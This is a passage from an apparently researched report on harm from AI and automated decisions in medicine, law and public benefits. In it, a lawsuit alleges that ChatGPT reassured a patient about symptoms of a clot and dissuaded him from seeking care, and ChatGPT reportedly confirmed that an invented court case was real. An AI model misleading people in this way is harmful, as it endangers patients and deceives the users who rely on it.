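Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, but this could partly reflect more use, because nobody has published the number of operations in each period. The FDA also warns that its reports often lack detail, sometimes describe the same incident twice and cannot establish blame on their own. Acclarent described TruDi's AI as identifying parts of the anatomy and calculating a path between two points, but most of the reports concern the position of the instrument, which a navigation system has to track with or without AI. Adding the AI software may have disrupted this tracking,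 but the reports don't show whether it did.

Recalls offer somewhat firmer evidence, since a company or regulator has at least concluded that a product needs correcting. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls involving 60 devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls, while others concerned physical or biochemical hazards that may have had nothing to do with AI. Forty-three percent of all the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly double the share for all devices cleared by the same route.

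That route, known as 510(k), lets a company sell a device without testing it on patients if it is similar enough to one already on sale. The older device does not have to contain AI.

The 43% is a share of recalls, and the recalled devices averaged three recalls each, so a few products could account for many of the early ones. Counted by device, about 3.4% had a recall within one year and 8.2% within five. Recalls in a new class of products also tend to be early, because the newest products haven't been on sale long enough to have late ones. The figures by device are adjusted for this, and even so, about two-fifths of the devices recalled within five years were recalled in the first.

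Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 43 recalled devices among 903. They estimated that the risk of recall was 1.39 times as high when information on clinical studies was missing, but their range of 0.84 to 3.52 includes 1, which would mean no difference. Better testing before sale would probably catch some of these faults, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

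### An alert that never comes

A surgeon can question misleading information on a screen, but when a monitoring system fails to raise an alert, the doctor or nurse may have no reason to check on the patient.

Medtronic makes heart monitors that are implanted under the skin and use AI to sort real rhythm problems from false alarms. The company says the AI has greatly reduced false alerts while keeping the true ones, but acknowledges in its product literature that the AI can misclassify real abnormal rhythms or pauses. The FDA received at least 16 reports that monitors had failed to recognise such events. None of the reports mentioned an injury. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and found only one event that the device had missed. It attributed some of the others to problems with how the data were displayed. A display problem and a missed event could look the same to a doctor,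 who would see no abnormal rhythm in either case.

The best-known older case is a sepsis alert from Epic, whose software holds patient records in many American hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and delaying antibiotics can be fatal. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the alert against the records of 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. It went off in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Of the 843 sepsis cases it correctly flagged, there were only 183 in which staff had not given antibiotics in time.

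About one alert in eight was correct. By the threshold rule, examining a patient after an alert makes sense if missing a case of sepsis is more than about seven times as bad as an unnecessary examination, which it surely is, so each alert deserved a response. But the total number of alerts was a problem, because nearly a fifth of all hospital stays triggered at least one. Staff who answered every alert would still have had to find two-thirds of the sepsis cases without the system's help.

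A nurse at a bedside could not have detected the model's pattern of errors, because a nurse can learn very little from one false alarm, and a missed case looks like a patient who suddenly became worse. Researchers found the pattern only by comparing thousands of alerts with what later happened to the patients. Epic disputed the analysis, but in 2022 it revised the model and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

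Programs that read medical images are easier to check because the original image is still available. One report to the FDA alleged that Sonio Detect, a program for prenatal ultrasound, attached the wrong labels to parts of the fetus. The report did not mention any harm, and the program's owner said it did not indicate a safety issue. Someone who knows fetal anatomy can check a label against the image. A missed tumour is harder to catch because there is no label to check, so the radiologist has to find the tumour in the scan without the program's help.

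### Advice to a clinician

Language models produce whole plans of care, so one answer can include a dangerous suggestion and also omit an essential one. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of error. They took 100 questions, across ten specialties, that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent electronically to specialists, and reworked them so that nobody could identify the patients. For each case they listed the things a doctor might plausibly do, 4,249 in all. Three physicians rated every option on a nine-point scale, from severely harmful if done to severely harmful if left undone. An error counted as severe only if all three rated it that way.

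In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma wanted to continue treatment with the drug nivolumab after a serious reaction to an infusion. The better of two sample answers was to cancel the next dose and refer her urgently to an allergy specialist. The weaker one was to go ahead with the infusion at a slower rate, with other drugs to dampen the reaction. A doctor could challenge that plan because the risky step is written in it.

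Twenty prominent language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of these errors were omissions. The clinical tools generally did better than the general-purpose models. All the systems did worse when physicians changed details of a case that should not have affected the advice.

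*IatroBench* (2026), a separate test of six models, found a similar pattern. The models averaged between 0.79 and 2.28 for harmful omissions but no more than 0.61 for harmful suggestions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the lowest reported score for harmful suggestions, 0.09, but still scored 1.13 for omissions. Opus, one of the six models, also did the grading and received a low omission score of 0.79, so the ranking of the models is less reliable than the general pattern.

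The scoring method may exaggerate omissions. An AI grader compared each answer in the NOHARM test with the list of rated actions, and it often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without advice. The grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, though. Wu and colleagues say that their percentages describe performance on selected cases, not rates of harm in real clinics. The cases were puzzling outpatient problems, mostly of low urgency, so the results may not apply to hospital wards.

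The split matters more to someone checking the advice than the exact percentages do. A doctor can find a dangerous drug on a list by looking up each one, but to notice that a test is missing, the doctor has to know that this patient needed it. An incomplete answer can look as polished as a complete one. Doctors usually have time to check, since they can read the advice before ordering anything, but that time doesn't help them find an omission unless they have some idea of what is missing.

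The same researchers ran a randomised study with 101 generalist physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases, two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved their scores, but they often left out good recommendations that the assistant had given them, and many AI systems working alone scored higher. Adding all of the assistant's suggestions to the physicians' own plans would have produced better scores than either the physicians or the AI achieved, because each included good recommendations that the other left out. An error can therefore reach the patient when a clinician relies on an incomplete list from the AI or leaves out its good recommendations.

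### Advice to a patient

When a patient consults a chatbot alone, no clinician reads the answer first. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI over advice from ChatGPT. The account below comes from his complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Winters v. OpenAI* (2026), and no court has yet tested its allegations.

Winters says the doctors he saw for years largely dismissed his symptoms. He began using ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, in June 2024. When he asked about a numb thigh that October, it explained possible causes and told him to consult a healthcare provider. The complaint alleges that such advice became rarer as the conversations grew longer. ChatGPT allegedly diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure, and drew up a recovery plan. It told him that his dizzy spells were not yet serious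 and that he should rest in a recliner and limit his movement.

On 13 July 2025, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed a Florida man. Hours earlier, he had asked ChatGPT about tenderness in his groin, and it had allegedly called the symptom "not something dangerous". He says his doctors thought his immobility was the likely cause of the clots. OpenAI says the chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, CBS News reported in *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026).

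If the account is accurate, ChatGPT made two errors. Its advice to stay still raised the risk of a clot, and its later reassurance delayed treatment for it. A clinician who knew that he had barely moved for weeks would probably have wanted to rule out a clot. Testing for one doesn't require certainty, since even the threshold for treating a suspected clot was only about 22% in the earlier example. His family urged him to get medical care, but according to the complaint, ChatGPT had convinced him that he didn't need it. The complaint quotes a selection of several hundred messages, and the full record may look different.

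In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 descriptions of patients and varied details such as race, sex and whether friends had played down the symptoms, which produced 960 responses. In each response, ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department.

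In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health recommended care within 24 to 48 hours instead of emergency care. This figure attracted a lot of attention, but it rests on only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further test of strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other textbook emergencies, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses. In the asthma case, it noted a rise in carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, but discounted this sign because the patient could still speak in full sentences. A patient reading that explanation would need some medical knowledge to spot the mistake.

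The test may also have caused some of the errors. It required a single-letter answer and ruled out follow-up questions, which is not how people use chatbots. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same emergency cases to six other models. With the original instructions, the models understated the urgency in 17% of responses. When the researchers rewrote the cases as ordinary messages and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50%, but all the answers counted as understating the urgency had recommended same-day care, which the graders placed in the 24-to-48-hour category. In a separate experiment with an asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 trials when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely.

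This doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test it; OpenAI did not offer it in their region. But it does mean that the 52% shouldn't be read as the share of emergencies that chatbots miss. Also, 60% of the free answers gave advice that depended on something the patient had to check or report, which may be the hardest part for someone who is struggling to breathe.

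Newer models still make these errors in some high-risk cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) compared three chatbots on questions about breathing and the lungs. ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 4 of its 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 of 50, and Grok 4.1 in 11 of 50. The samples are too small to give precise error rates, but the choice of chatbot seems to matter.

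A chatbot that gives good answers in a test may still be little help to the person using it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 people and randomly assigned them to use a language model or whatever source they preferred. Tested alone, the models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models identified one in fewer than 35%, no better than the group without them. The models were older ones, but the result shows that information can get lost when a patient omits a symptom or doesn't take in the chatbot's answer.

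### Ordinary medical error and the missing total

Misdiagnosis also harms patients when no AI is involved. David Newman-Toker and colleagues estimated in 2023 that it kills or permanently disables about 795,000 Americans a year, with a plausible range of 598,000 to just over a million. Sepsis and blood clots in the veins, the conditions in two of the cases above, are among the five diseases that contribute most to that harm.

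This number is far larger than the ten injuries reported for the TruDi sinus device, but the two figures measure different things. Newman-Toker's team multiplied the number of people who get each disease by estimated rates of misdiagnosis and serious harm, so its figure includes errors that nobody reported. The TruDi figure includes only injuries that somebody noticed, connected with the device and reported to the FDA. An equivalent estimate for AI would need error rates from real use, and most of the available rates come from written test cases.

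Direct comparisons are more useful, though they are few and narrow. *First, do NOHARM* included an imaginary adviser who recommended nothing, which had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the AI systems. That comparison is relevant to a patient who would otherwise wait months for a specialist, but much less so to one who can see a good doctor tomorrow. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses gave children the same urgency rating as physicians in 53% of cases, compared with 76% for ChatGPT 4o and 47% for Grok 3. The study used the physicians' ratings as the standard, and those could have been wrong too. The results still suggest that a chatbot may be better or worse than triage by nurses, depending on which chatbot a hospital picks.

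No one can yet give a total for injuries caused by medical AI. Reuters found at least 1,401 FDA reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the agency's list of AI products, but only 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The others may have involved faults unrelated to AI, such as a flat battery, or AI errors that the person filing the report didn't recognise. The agency says its list of AI devices is incomplete. It has lost about 15 of the 40 or so scientists in the unit that specialised in assessing AI devices, according to current and former staff.

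Device reports would miss much of the harm from language models anyway. If a doctor consults one and forgets to order a test, the patient's record may show only that nobody ordered it. If a chatbot tells someone to stay at home and they die there, their family may never see the conversation. Even an investigator who had the whole conversation would need to work out what the patient would have done without the chatbot. Winters, for example, might have seen another doctor or kept searching the internet. Device reports would also miss the benefits, because someone who went to hospital in time on a chatbot's advice has no injury to report.

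## How do invented or misread authorities get into court filings?

Errors in court filings are easier to study than errors in medical advice because filings are usually public, the other side has a strong reason to look for errors, and judges who find them often say so in a written decision.

In common-law countries such as the United States and England, courts decide cases by applying statutes and earlier court decisions, which lawyers call authorities. In a brief, the written argument filed with the court, a lawyer cites an authority for each statement about the law so that the judge can check it rather than rely on the lawyer's opinion. The judge has to follow a controlling decision, usually one made by a higher court in the same system, but can choose not to follow one that is only persuasive.

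Judges depend on lawyers for much of their legal research. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Judge Bush (2026) describes two Tennessee lawyers whose briefs contained more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit had to verify every citation itself, and it now has to do the same with anything else the two lawyers write. They refused to say whether they had used AI, and LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) points out that the court did not expressly find that they had, though fake cases cause a court the same trouble either way.

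### Which errors are hardest to catch?

The first three examples in this table come from the appendix to Bush's opinion.

| Error | Example | How a checker finds it |
|---|---|---|
| A case that does not exist | "Berg v. Knox County", with a database number that leads nowhere | Look up the citation |
| A false quotation | Three phrases attributed to the Supreme Court's *Fox v. Vice*, none of which appears in it | Search the text of the decision |
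| A real case that does not support the claim | A Supreme Court decision about a debtor's failure to serve papers on a creditor, cited on filing deadlines and access to a court's electronic system | Read the decision and understand it |
| A controlling case left out | Nothing in the brief to point to | Know the field, or repeat the research |

Checking whether a case exists takes almost no legal knowledge, and free software can look up all the citations in a brief at once, but the check still takes some care. The Tennessee lawyers also cited a "Jones v. Hamilton County" at a page number that belongs to an unrelated case about unfair competition. A real decision has that name, but in it the court upheld the kind of sanctions (penalties for misconduct in a case) that the brief said the court had ruled out. Someone who searched only for the name would have found a real case and might have stopped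 there.

A misread case takes longer to catch than an invented one because somebody has to read it. Lawyers also disagree in good faith about what a decision stands for, so a plainly wrong reading can pass for a bold one. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, adds another problem, which is citing real cases that a later court has overturned. Lawyers find those with a citator, a database that records how later courts have treated each decision.

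When a filing omits a relevant case, a checker has nothing on the page to look up, just as when medical advice omits a test. A search that finds no missing case may simply have been a poor search. The opponent will probably cite a decision that damages the filing's argument, but has no reason to cite one that would have helped it. American lawyers must disclose a controlling decision that goes directly against their client if the other side has not, but only if they know about it, and a lawyer who leaves the research to a machine may never learn of it.

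In terms of the earlier formula for review, checking costs more further down the table and probably catches a smaller share of errors.

### How a fake case reaches the judge

Citations have a rigid format, so a language model can produce a convincing citation to a case that doesn't exist. Bush quotes a California court's observation that this is more likely when few or no real authorities support what the user has asked for. Invented cases therefore tend to appear where the argument is weakest and the lawyer needs to know that there is no authority for it.

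The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline that led to sanctions in June 2023. *AI Hallucination Cases*, the French lawyer Damien Charlotin's public database of decisions about such errors, records that the claimant's lawyers turned to ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. They cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers challenged these citations, the claimant's lawyers filed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. Screenshots in the court record show ChatGPT confirming that one of the cases was real, according to *Oregon AI Sanction*, an account by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. This made the lawyers more confident, but it was not new evidence because it came from the same model.

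A draft can also pass through several people without any of them checking it. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, three briefs cited 15 nonexistent cases. The judge thought the client, Joanne Couvrette, had likely used AI to draft them. Her lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, was from California and could take part only with a local lawyer, Timothy Murphy. Murphy gave the first brief a cursory look three days after it was filed and did not review the others.

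When the defendants pointed out the fake cases, Brigandi deleted them but left in the statements of law the cases were supposed to support. The judge called this an attempted cover-up. Brigandi has since told the court that he never used AI. Even if that is true, a lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for its citations no matter who drafted it.

### A large firm with a policy

On 9 April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious law firms in the United States, filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court in a case about Prince Global Holdings. Boies Schiller Flexner, a firm on the other side, told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist, Legal Cheek reported.

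Nine days after the filing, Andrew Dietderich, co-head of Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring group, apologised to the judge in a letter and confirmed that some of the errors came from AI. He wrote that the firm had comprehensive policies and training requirements (Legal IT Insider, *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*). The firm also admitted that its standard review had missed the errors (Bar and Bench, *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors*). It then checked its other filings in the case and found only clerical or other minor mistakes (Law360, *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*).

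A trainee with the Bankruptcy Code open could have found the misquotations, so a lack of expertise probably isn't why they were missed. A policy can require people to check every source, and a course can teach them how, but neither shows that anyone did so before a particular motion was filed. An emergency also leaves less time to check.

An opponent with a reason to look caught the problem. Opponents also raised it in *Mata*, in the Oregon case and, in a footnote, in the Sixth Circuit. However, Sullivan & Cromwell had asked for some of its relief *ex parte*, meaning before the other side has been heard. A judge ruling on such a request may have nobody to point out a fake case.

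Another firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees when a court found false quotations in one of its filings. The lawyer responsible chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. The cases were real, but according to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, his correction removed the quotation marks and kept the inaccurate account of them. The court ordered him to pay $2,500. A proper correction would have required him to read the decisions and perhaps give up the argument.

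### What the lawyers paid and the clients lost

The penalty in *Mata* was $5,000. The lawyers also had to write to their client and to each judge they had falsely named as the author of a decision.

The Oregon penalty came to $110,204, the largest among the American cases in Charlotin's database in October 2026. Only $15,500 of it was a fine, which Judge Mark Clarke calculated using amounts set by Oregon's state appeals court, $500 for each invented case and $1,000 for each false quotation. The rest was for the defendants' legal fees, and Murphy had to pay 15% of those. Clarke reasoned that a fixed fine might not deter anyone, because a lawyer could decide that the time saved by a chatbot was worth it.

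Couvrette may have lost far more than her lawyers did. She had sought $12 million, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*. Before any court had ruled on the merits of her side's claims, the judge dismissed them with prejudice, so they cannot be brought again. She is an unusual client because the judge held her partly responsible for the errors. Her side appealed in July 2026.

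The Sixth Circuit fined each of the two lawyers $15,000 and ordered them to pay their opponents' legal fees for three appeals, plus double costs. The law firm Dinsmore & Shohl put the total at more than $100,000 in *6th Circuit Court Of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions For Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals* (2026). Bush wrote that smaller fines had "plainly been inadequate", given how many such cases were still arriving. The court did not penalise the client, Glenn Whiting, because it had no evidence that he took part. But he lost his appeals, and the court thought that at least some genuine case law might have supported him. Better research might have changed nothing, but the errors still harmed him because the court now views his lawyers' cases with scepticism.

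In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi dispute over legal fees, the opposing side was no safeguard against invented citations because both sides filed briefs containing citations that AI had made up, as Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* describes. In June 2026 the judge removed all four lawyers, imposed $8,000 in fines and barred two of them from practising in the district for two years, according to *Judge Boots 4 Lawyers From Case After Both Sides Caught Misusing AI* (Mealey's, 2026). 404 Media's *Judge Learns Lawyers on Both Sides of Case Used AI, Cancels Trial* reported that she also cancelled the trial.

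Some courts now expect opposing lawyers to do this checking. Currier (2026) quotes an ABA Journal report that judges in at least two cases refused fees or other relief to lawyers who had not pointed out the other side's AI errors.

Most penalties are much smaller than these. Vaquill counted 587 American decisions involving lawyers in Charlotin's database, of which 158 recorded a payment of more than $1. The median payment was $3,000, including awards of legal fees as well as fines. Judges also differ widely in how they respond to bad citations. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a Seventh Circuit case in which the majority responded to what a dissenting colleague called "an astonishing number" of them with a reminder to take care.

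Some lawyers win despite invented citations because they were right on the merits, Charlotin told AFP in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). But Oregon's Supreme Court threw out an entire proceeding after the people who brought it admitted to fabricated citations and then, less than 12 hours later, filed a document with more of them, the State of Oregon reported.

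### What the database counts

Charlotin's database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported the newest total, 2,334, on 23 November. There were 14 American decisions involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 by 12 October.

An error gets into the database only if someone noticed it, the court wrote about it and Charlotin or one of his contacts found the decision. Many of these decisions ended in a warning or no penalty. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), had listed 100 cases by October, including suspected ones. Some of the growth since 2024 may come from judges and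 opponents looking harder, but that probably doesn't explain all of a rise from 14 to 207 in one year.

The recorded errors are also skewed towards those that are easy to prove. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) reports that fabricated citations were the most common type up to mid-December 2025, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations. AI may invent cases more often than it misreads them, or courts may just catch more of the inventions. A controlling case that both sides overlooked would not be recorded at all.

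Robert reports that the quarterly count has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. He also says that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered", which is fair, since American courts alone receive millions of new cases a year. But nobody knows how many filings use AI or how many of their errors went unchallenged, so the database can't be used to calculate an error rate.

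Some of the fall may also disappear as more decisions come to light. The database grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, more than the 117 decisions dated to the fourth quarter, so some of the additions must have been older. The count would also drop if AI tools stopped inventing cases but kept misreading real ones, even if just as many briefs contained an error.

### Who gets caught?

*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, a Stanford study by Riana Pfefferkorn, examined 114 American cases involving lawyers from the database, covering June 2023 to early October 2025. Of the 129 firms responsible, half were lawyers practising alone, 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers, and only two had more than 1,000. The lawyers represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%.

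Solo lawyers have no colleague to read a draft and may be unable to afford a full research subscription, as in *Mata*. But the 90% figure doesn't show that small firms make more errors per brief. Pfefferkorn describes the profession as dominated by small practices, so they would make up most of any list of firms. A fair comparison would need the number of AI-assisted filings from firms of each size. Large firms may also catch more of their errors before filing, though Sullivan & Cromwell's review did not catch its errors.

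People without a lawyer are an even larger group, accounting for 885 of the 1,492 American entries in Vaquill's count. Many use a chatbot because they can't afford a lawyer, and they are the least likely to recognise a misread case. Someone who has to answer a lawyer's fake citations alone is in the worst position, because the opposing side is usually the one that checks them.

### Do specialist research tools solve the problem?

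Legal research companies sell AI tools that search a collection of real decisions and then write an answer from what they find. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, should make invented cases rarer because the tool has real ones to cite. But the search can miss the controlling decision, and the model can misread the decisions it retrieves.

In a 2025 paper, Varun Magesh and colleagues tested several such tools and found error rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. They counted an answer as an error if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that did not support it, so the rates do not measure how often the tools invented cases. The companies have since changed their products, so the rates may not apply to current versions.

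In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit dealt with *United States v. Farris*, in which a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from the makers of the legal database Westlaw. The court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal technology companies. Among the American lawyers' cases that name a tool, Vaquill counted about 57 that mention ChatGPT or a related model and 30 to 40 that mention a product sold to lawyers. The figures aren't enough to tell which kind of tool is safer, because nobody knows how much lawyers use each one and the tool is unknown in four out of five cases.

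Legal tech vendors' own assurances are of limited help. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) reports that Charlotin compared the vendors' marketing over time and found that most overstated how well their products avoid invented material, then backtracked, at least implicitly.

Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, has tested how well current models write whole briefs. Hicks reports that even the strongest sometimes conceded points the client did not need to give up, dropped good arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that a court had set aside. The cases were real, so looking up the citations would not have revealed these errors. A citator can find the decisions that are no longer good law. For the concessions and dropped arguments, Hicks recommends review by a lawyer who knows the client and the case. This is the most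 expensive check on her list, and people who use a chatbot in place of a lawyer don't have it.

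## What happens when the error is in an official decision about a person?

When a lawyer files a brief with invented cases, the other side has a reason to check it before the judge rules. Official decisions about a person often have no opposing side to do this. A detective who wants an arrest warrant normally deals only with the judge who signs it, and a benefits agency can decide that a claimant committed fraud before the claimant knows they are suspected. The person affected may never see the reasoning, and by the time they can object, they may be in jail or have lost their income.

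Court orders are the easiest official decisions to check, because both sides get a copy and usually have lawyers to read it.

### Two court orders

On 30 June 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors against the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later the company's lawyers wrote to him about errors in his opinion. Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed the errors in a letter to Neals. The opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that they said they had never made. It quoted passages that do not appear in the decisions it cited. It also misreported other courts' rulings on the question Neals had to decide, stating that they had refused to dismiss cases that they had dismissed.

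Neals withdrew the opinion the day after he got the lawyers' letter. Neals (2025) later explained that a law student working as an intern had used ChatGPT for the research, which broke both his rules and the law school's. Someone then put an early draft on the docket, the court's official record, before the usual review.

Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary restraining order with similar problems that July. Such an order is an emergency measure that takes effect before the court has fully heard the case. Wingate's order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not in the lawsuit, misquoted the statute and relied on sworn statements by four people who appear nowhere in the case, according to a second letter from Grassley (2025). The defendants pointed out the errors within two days. Wingate replaced the order, called the mistakes "clerical" and declined to explain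 further. In October, Wingate (2025) acknowledged that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to compile information from the docket, and that this draft had also gone out without the usual review.

Both judges then changed their rules. Neals put in writing his ban on using generative AI for research and drafting, and he expanded his review procedure. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft independently, and his staff attach a printed copy of every case cited. The printouts should expose invented cases. But the errors listed in his order concerned parties, a statute and sworn statements, so the second clerk would have to find those by comparing the draft with the case file. A written ban might not have stopped the intern, who was already breaking an unwritten one. Since both chambers already had a review that the drafts skipped, the most useful change would be to make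 it impossible to docket an unreviewed draft.

The lasting harm was probably small. Neals's new opinion in August reached the same result as the first.

### Guidance for judges

The federal judiciary sent interim guidance to all its judges and staff on 31 July 2025, eleven days after Wingate's order. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), the guidance cautions against delegating decisions to AI and recommends that users independently verify everything AI produces. It also reminds them that they are accountable for the work and asks them to consider whether to disclose their use of AI. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reported that the courts declined to release the guidance itself.

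More than a year later, a task force was still working on further guidance. Its head, Judge Sidney Thomas, said in September 2026 that it had produced 30 recommendations and might have more within a year, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026). Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) reported that, meanwhile, each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy.

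Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges and got 112 replies. Most respondents had used AI for court work. Thomsen, in *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*, reports that about 61% said they hadn't been offered AI training or didn't know whether they had, and that nearly a quarter had no official AI policy for their own staff. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, in which case the others could have had even less training.

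Some judges think a ban like Neals's is an overreaction. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who co-wrote the survey, wrote a 130-page ruling himself and then had an AI tool draft part of it from the public court documents. He told Bloomberg Government that with such tools the parties could have had a checked ruling in two months instead of ten. Waiting eight extra months harms the people in a lawsuit, though the time saved depends on how much of the checking a busy judge actually does.

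### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to decide who had obtained benefits by fraud. The system cost around $50 million. The agency was short of money after the recession and owed the federal government billions. State auditors had also found that it may have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments, according to University of Michigan STPP (2024).

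MiDAS applied rules that people had written and did not learn from data, so it was not AI in the modern sense. The federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019) summarised the claimants' account of how it worked. The software compared claimants' records with those of their employers, and a mismatch could start a fraud case. It might spread someone's earnings for a quarter evenly over its weeks, so a person who worked in January and claimed benefits in March appeared to have been working while claiming. It then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire asking, in effect, whether they had lied on purpose. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer used. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the system found fraud.

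The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefits, plus interest, so $2,600 of benefits could become a debt of $13,000. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds. The state later acknowledged that the fines were automatic and that no human double-checked the computer's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*. An earlier Bridge Michigan article reported that one woman near Detroit declared bankruptcy and that an electrician was told shortly before Christmas that he owed $13,000.

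The state's first review found that 93% of the fraud findings made without human review were wrong, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. That is a share of the accusations, not of all claims, and it doesn't show how much fraud the system missed. A later and larger review, which Robert Charette described in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018, covered findings up to 2015:

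| | Fraud findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these come to about 44,000 false accusations. The agency may have sent different kinds of cases to its staff, so the table can't show how many errors the staff prevented. But almost half of the findings were wrong even when a person was involved.

By late 2017 the state had refunded about $21 million. In October 2022 it agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action over the seizure of people's property without due process (State of Michigan, 2022). A judge gave final approval 15 months later, when some of those people had been waiting about ten years.

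The case is still relevant to AI because a better model would not have fixed most of what went wrong. The agency turned the software's flags into debts without having to show that claimants had lied, and it treated a failure to respond as an admission of guilt. One bad rule about quarterly earnings also produced the same false accusation for everyone with that pattern of work. The agency had a strong reason to catch fraud but faced few consequences for false accusations until people sued. A language model reading the same mismatched records could produce the same accusations with more convincing explanations.

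### Arrests after a face match

Police use face-recognition software to compare a picture of an unknown suspect with photographs of identified people. The software returns the faces that look most similar. Many police departments have policies that treat a match as a lead, not as grounds for an arrest.

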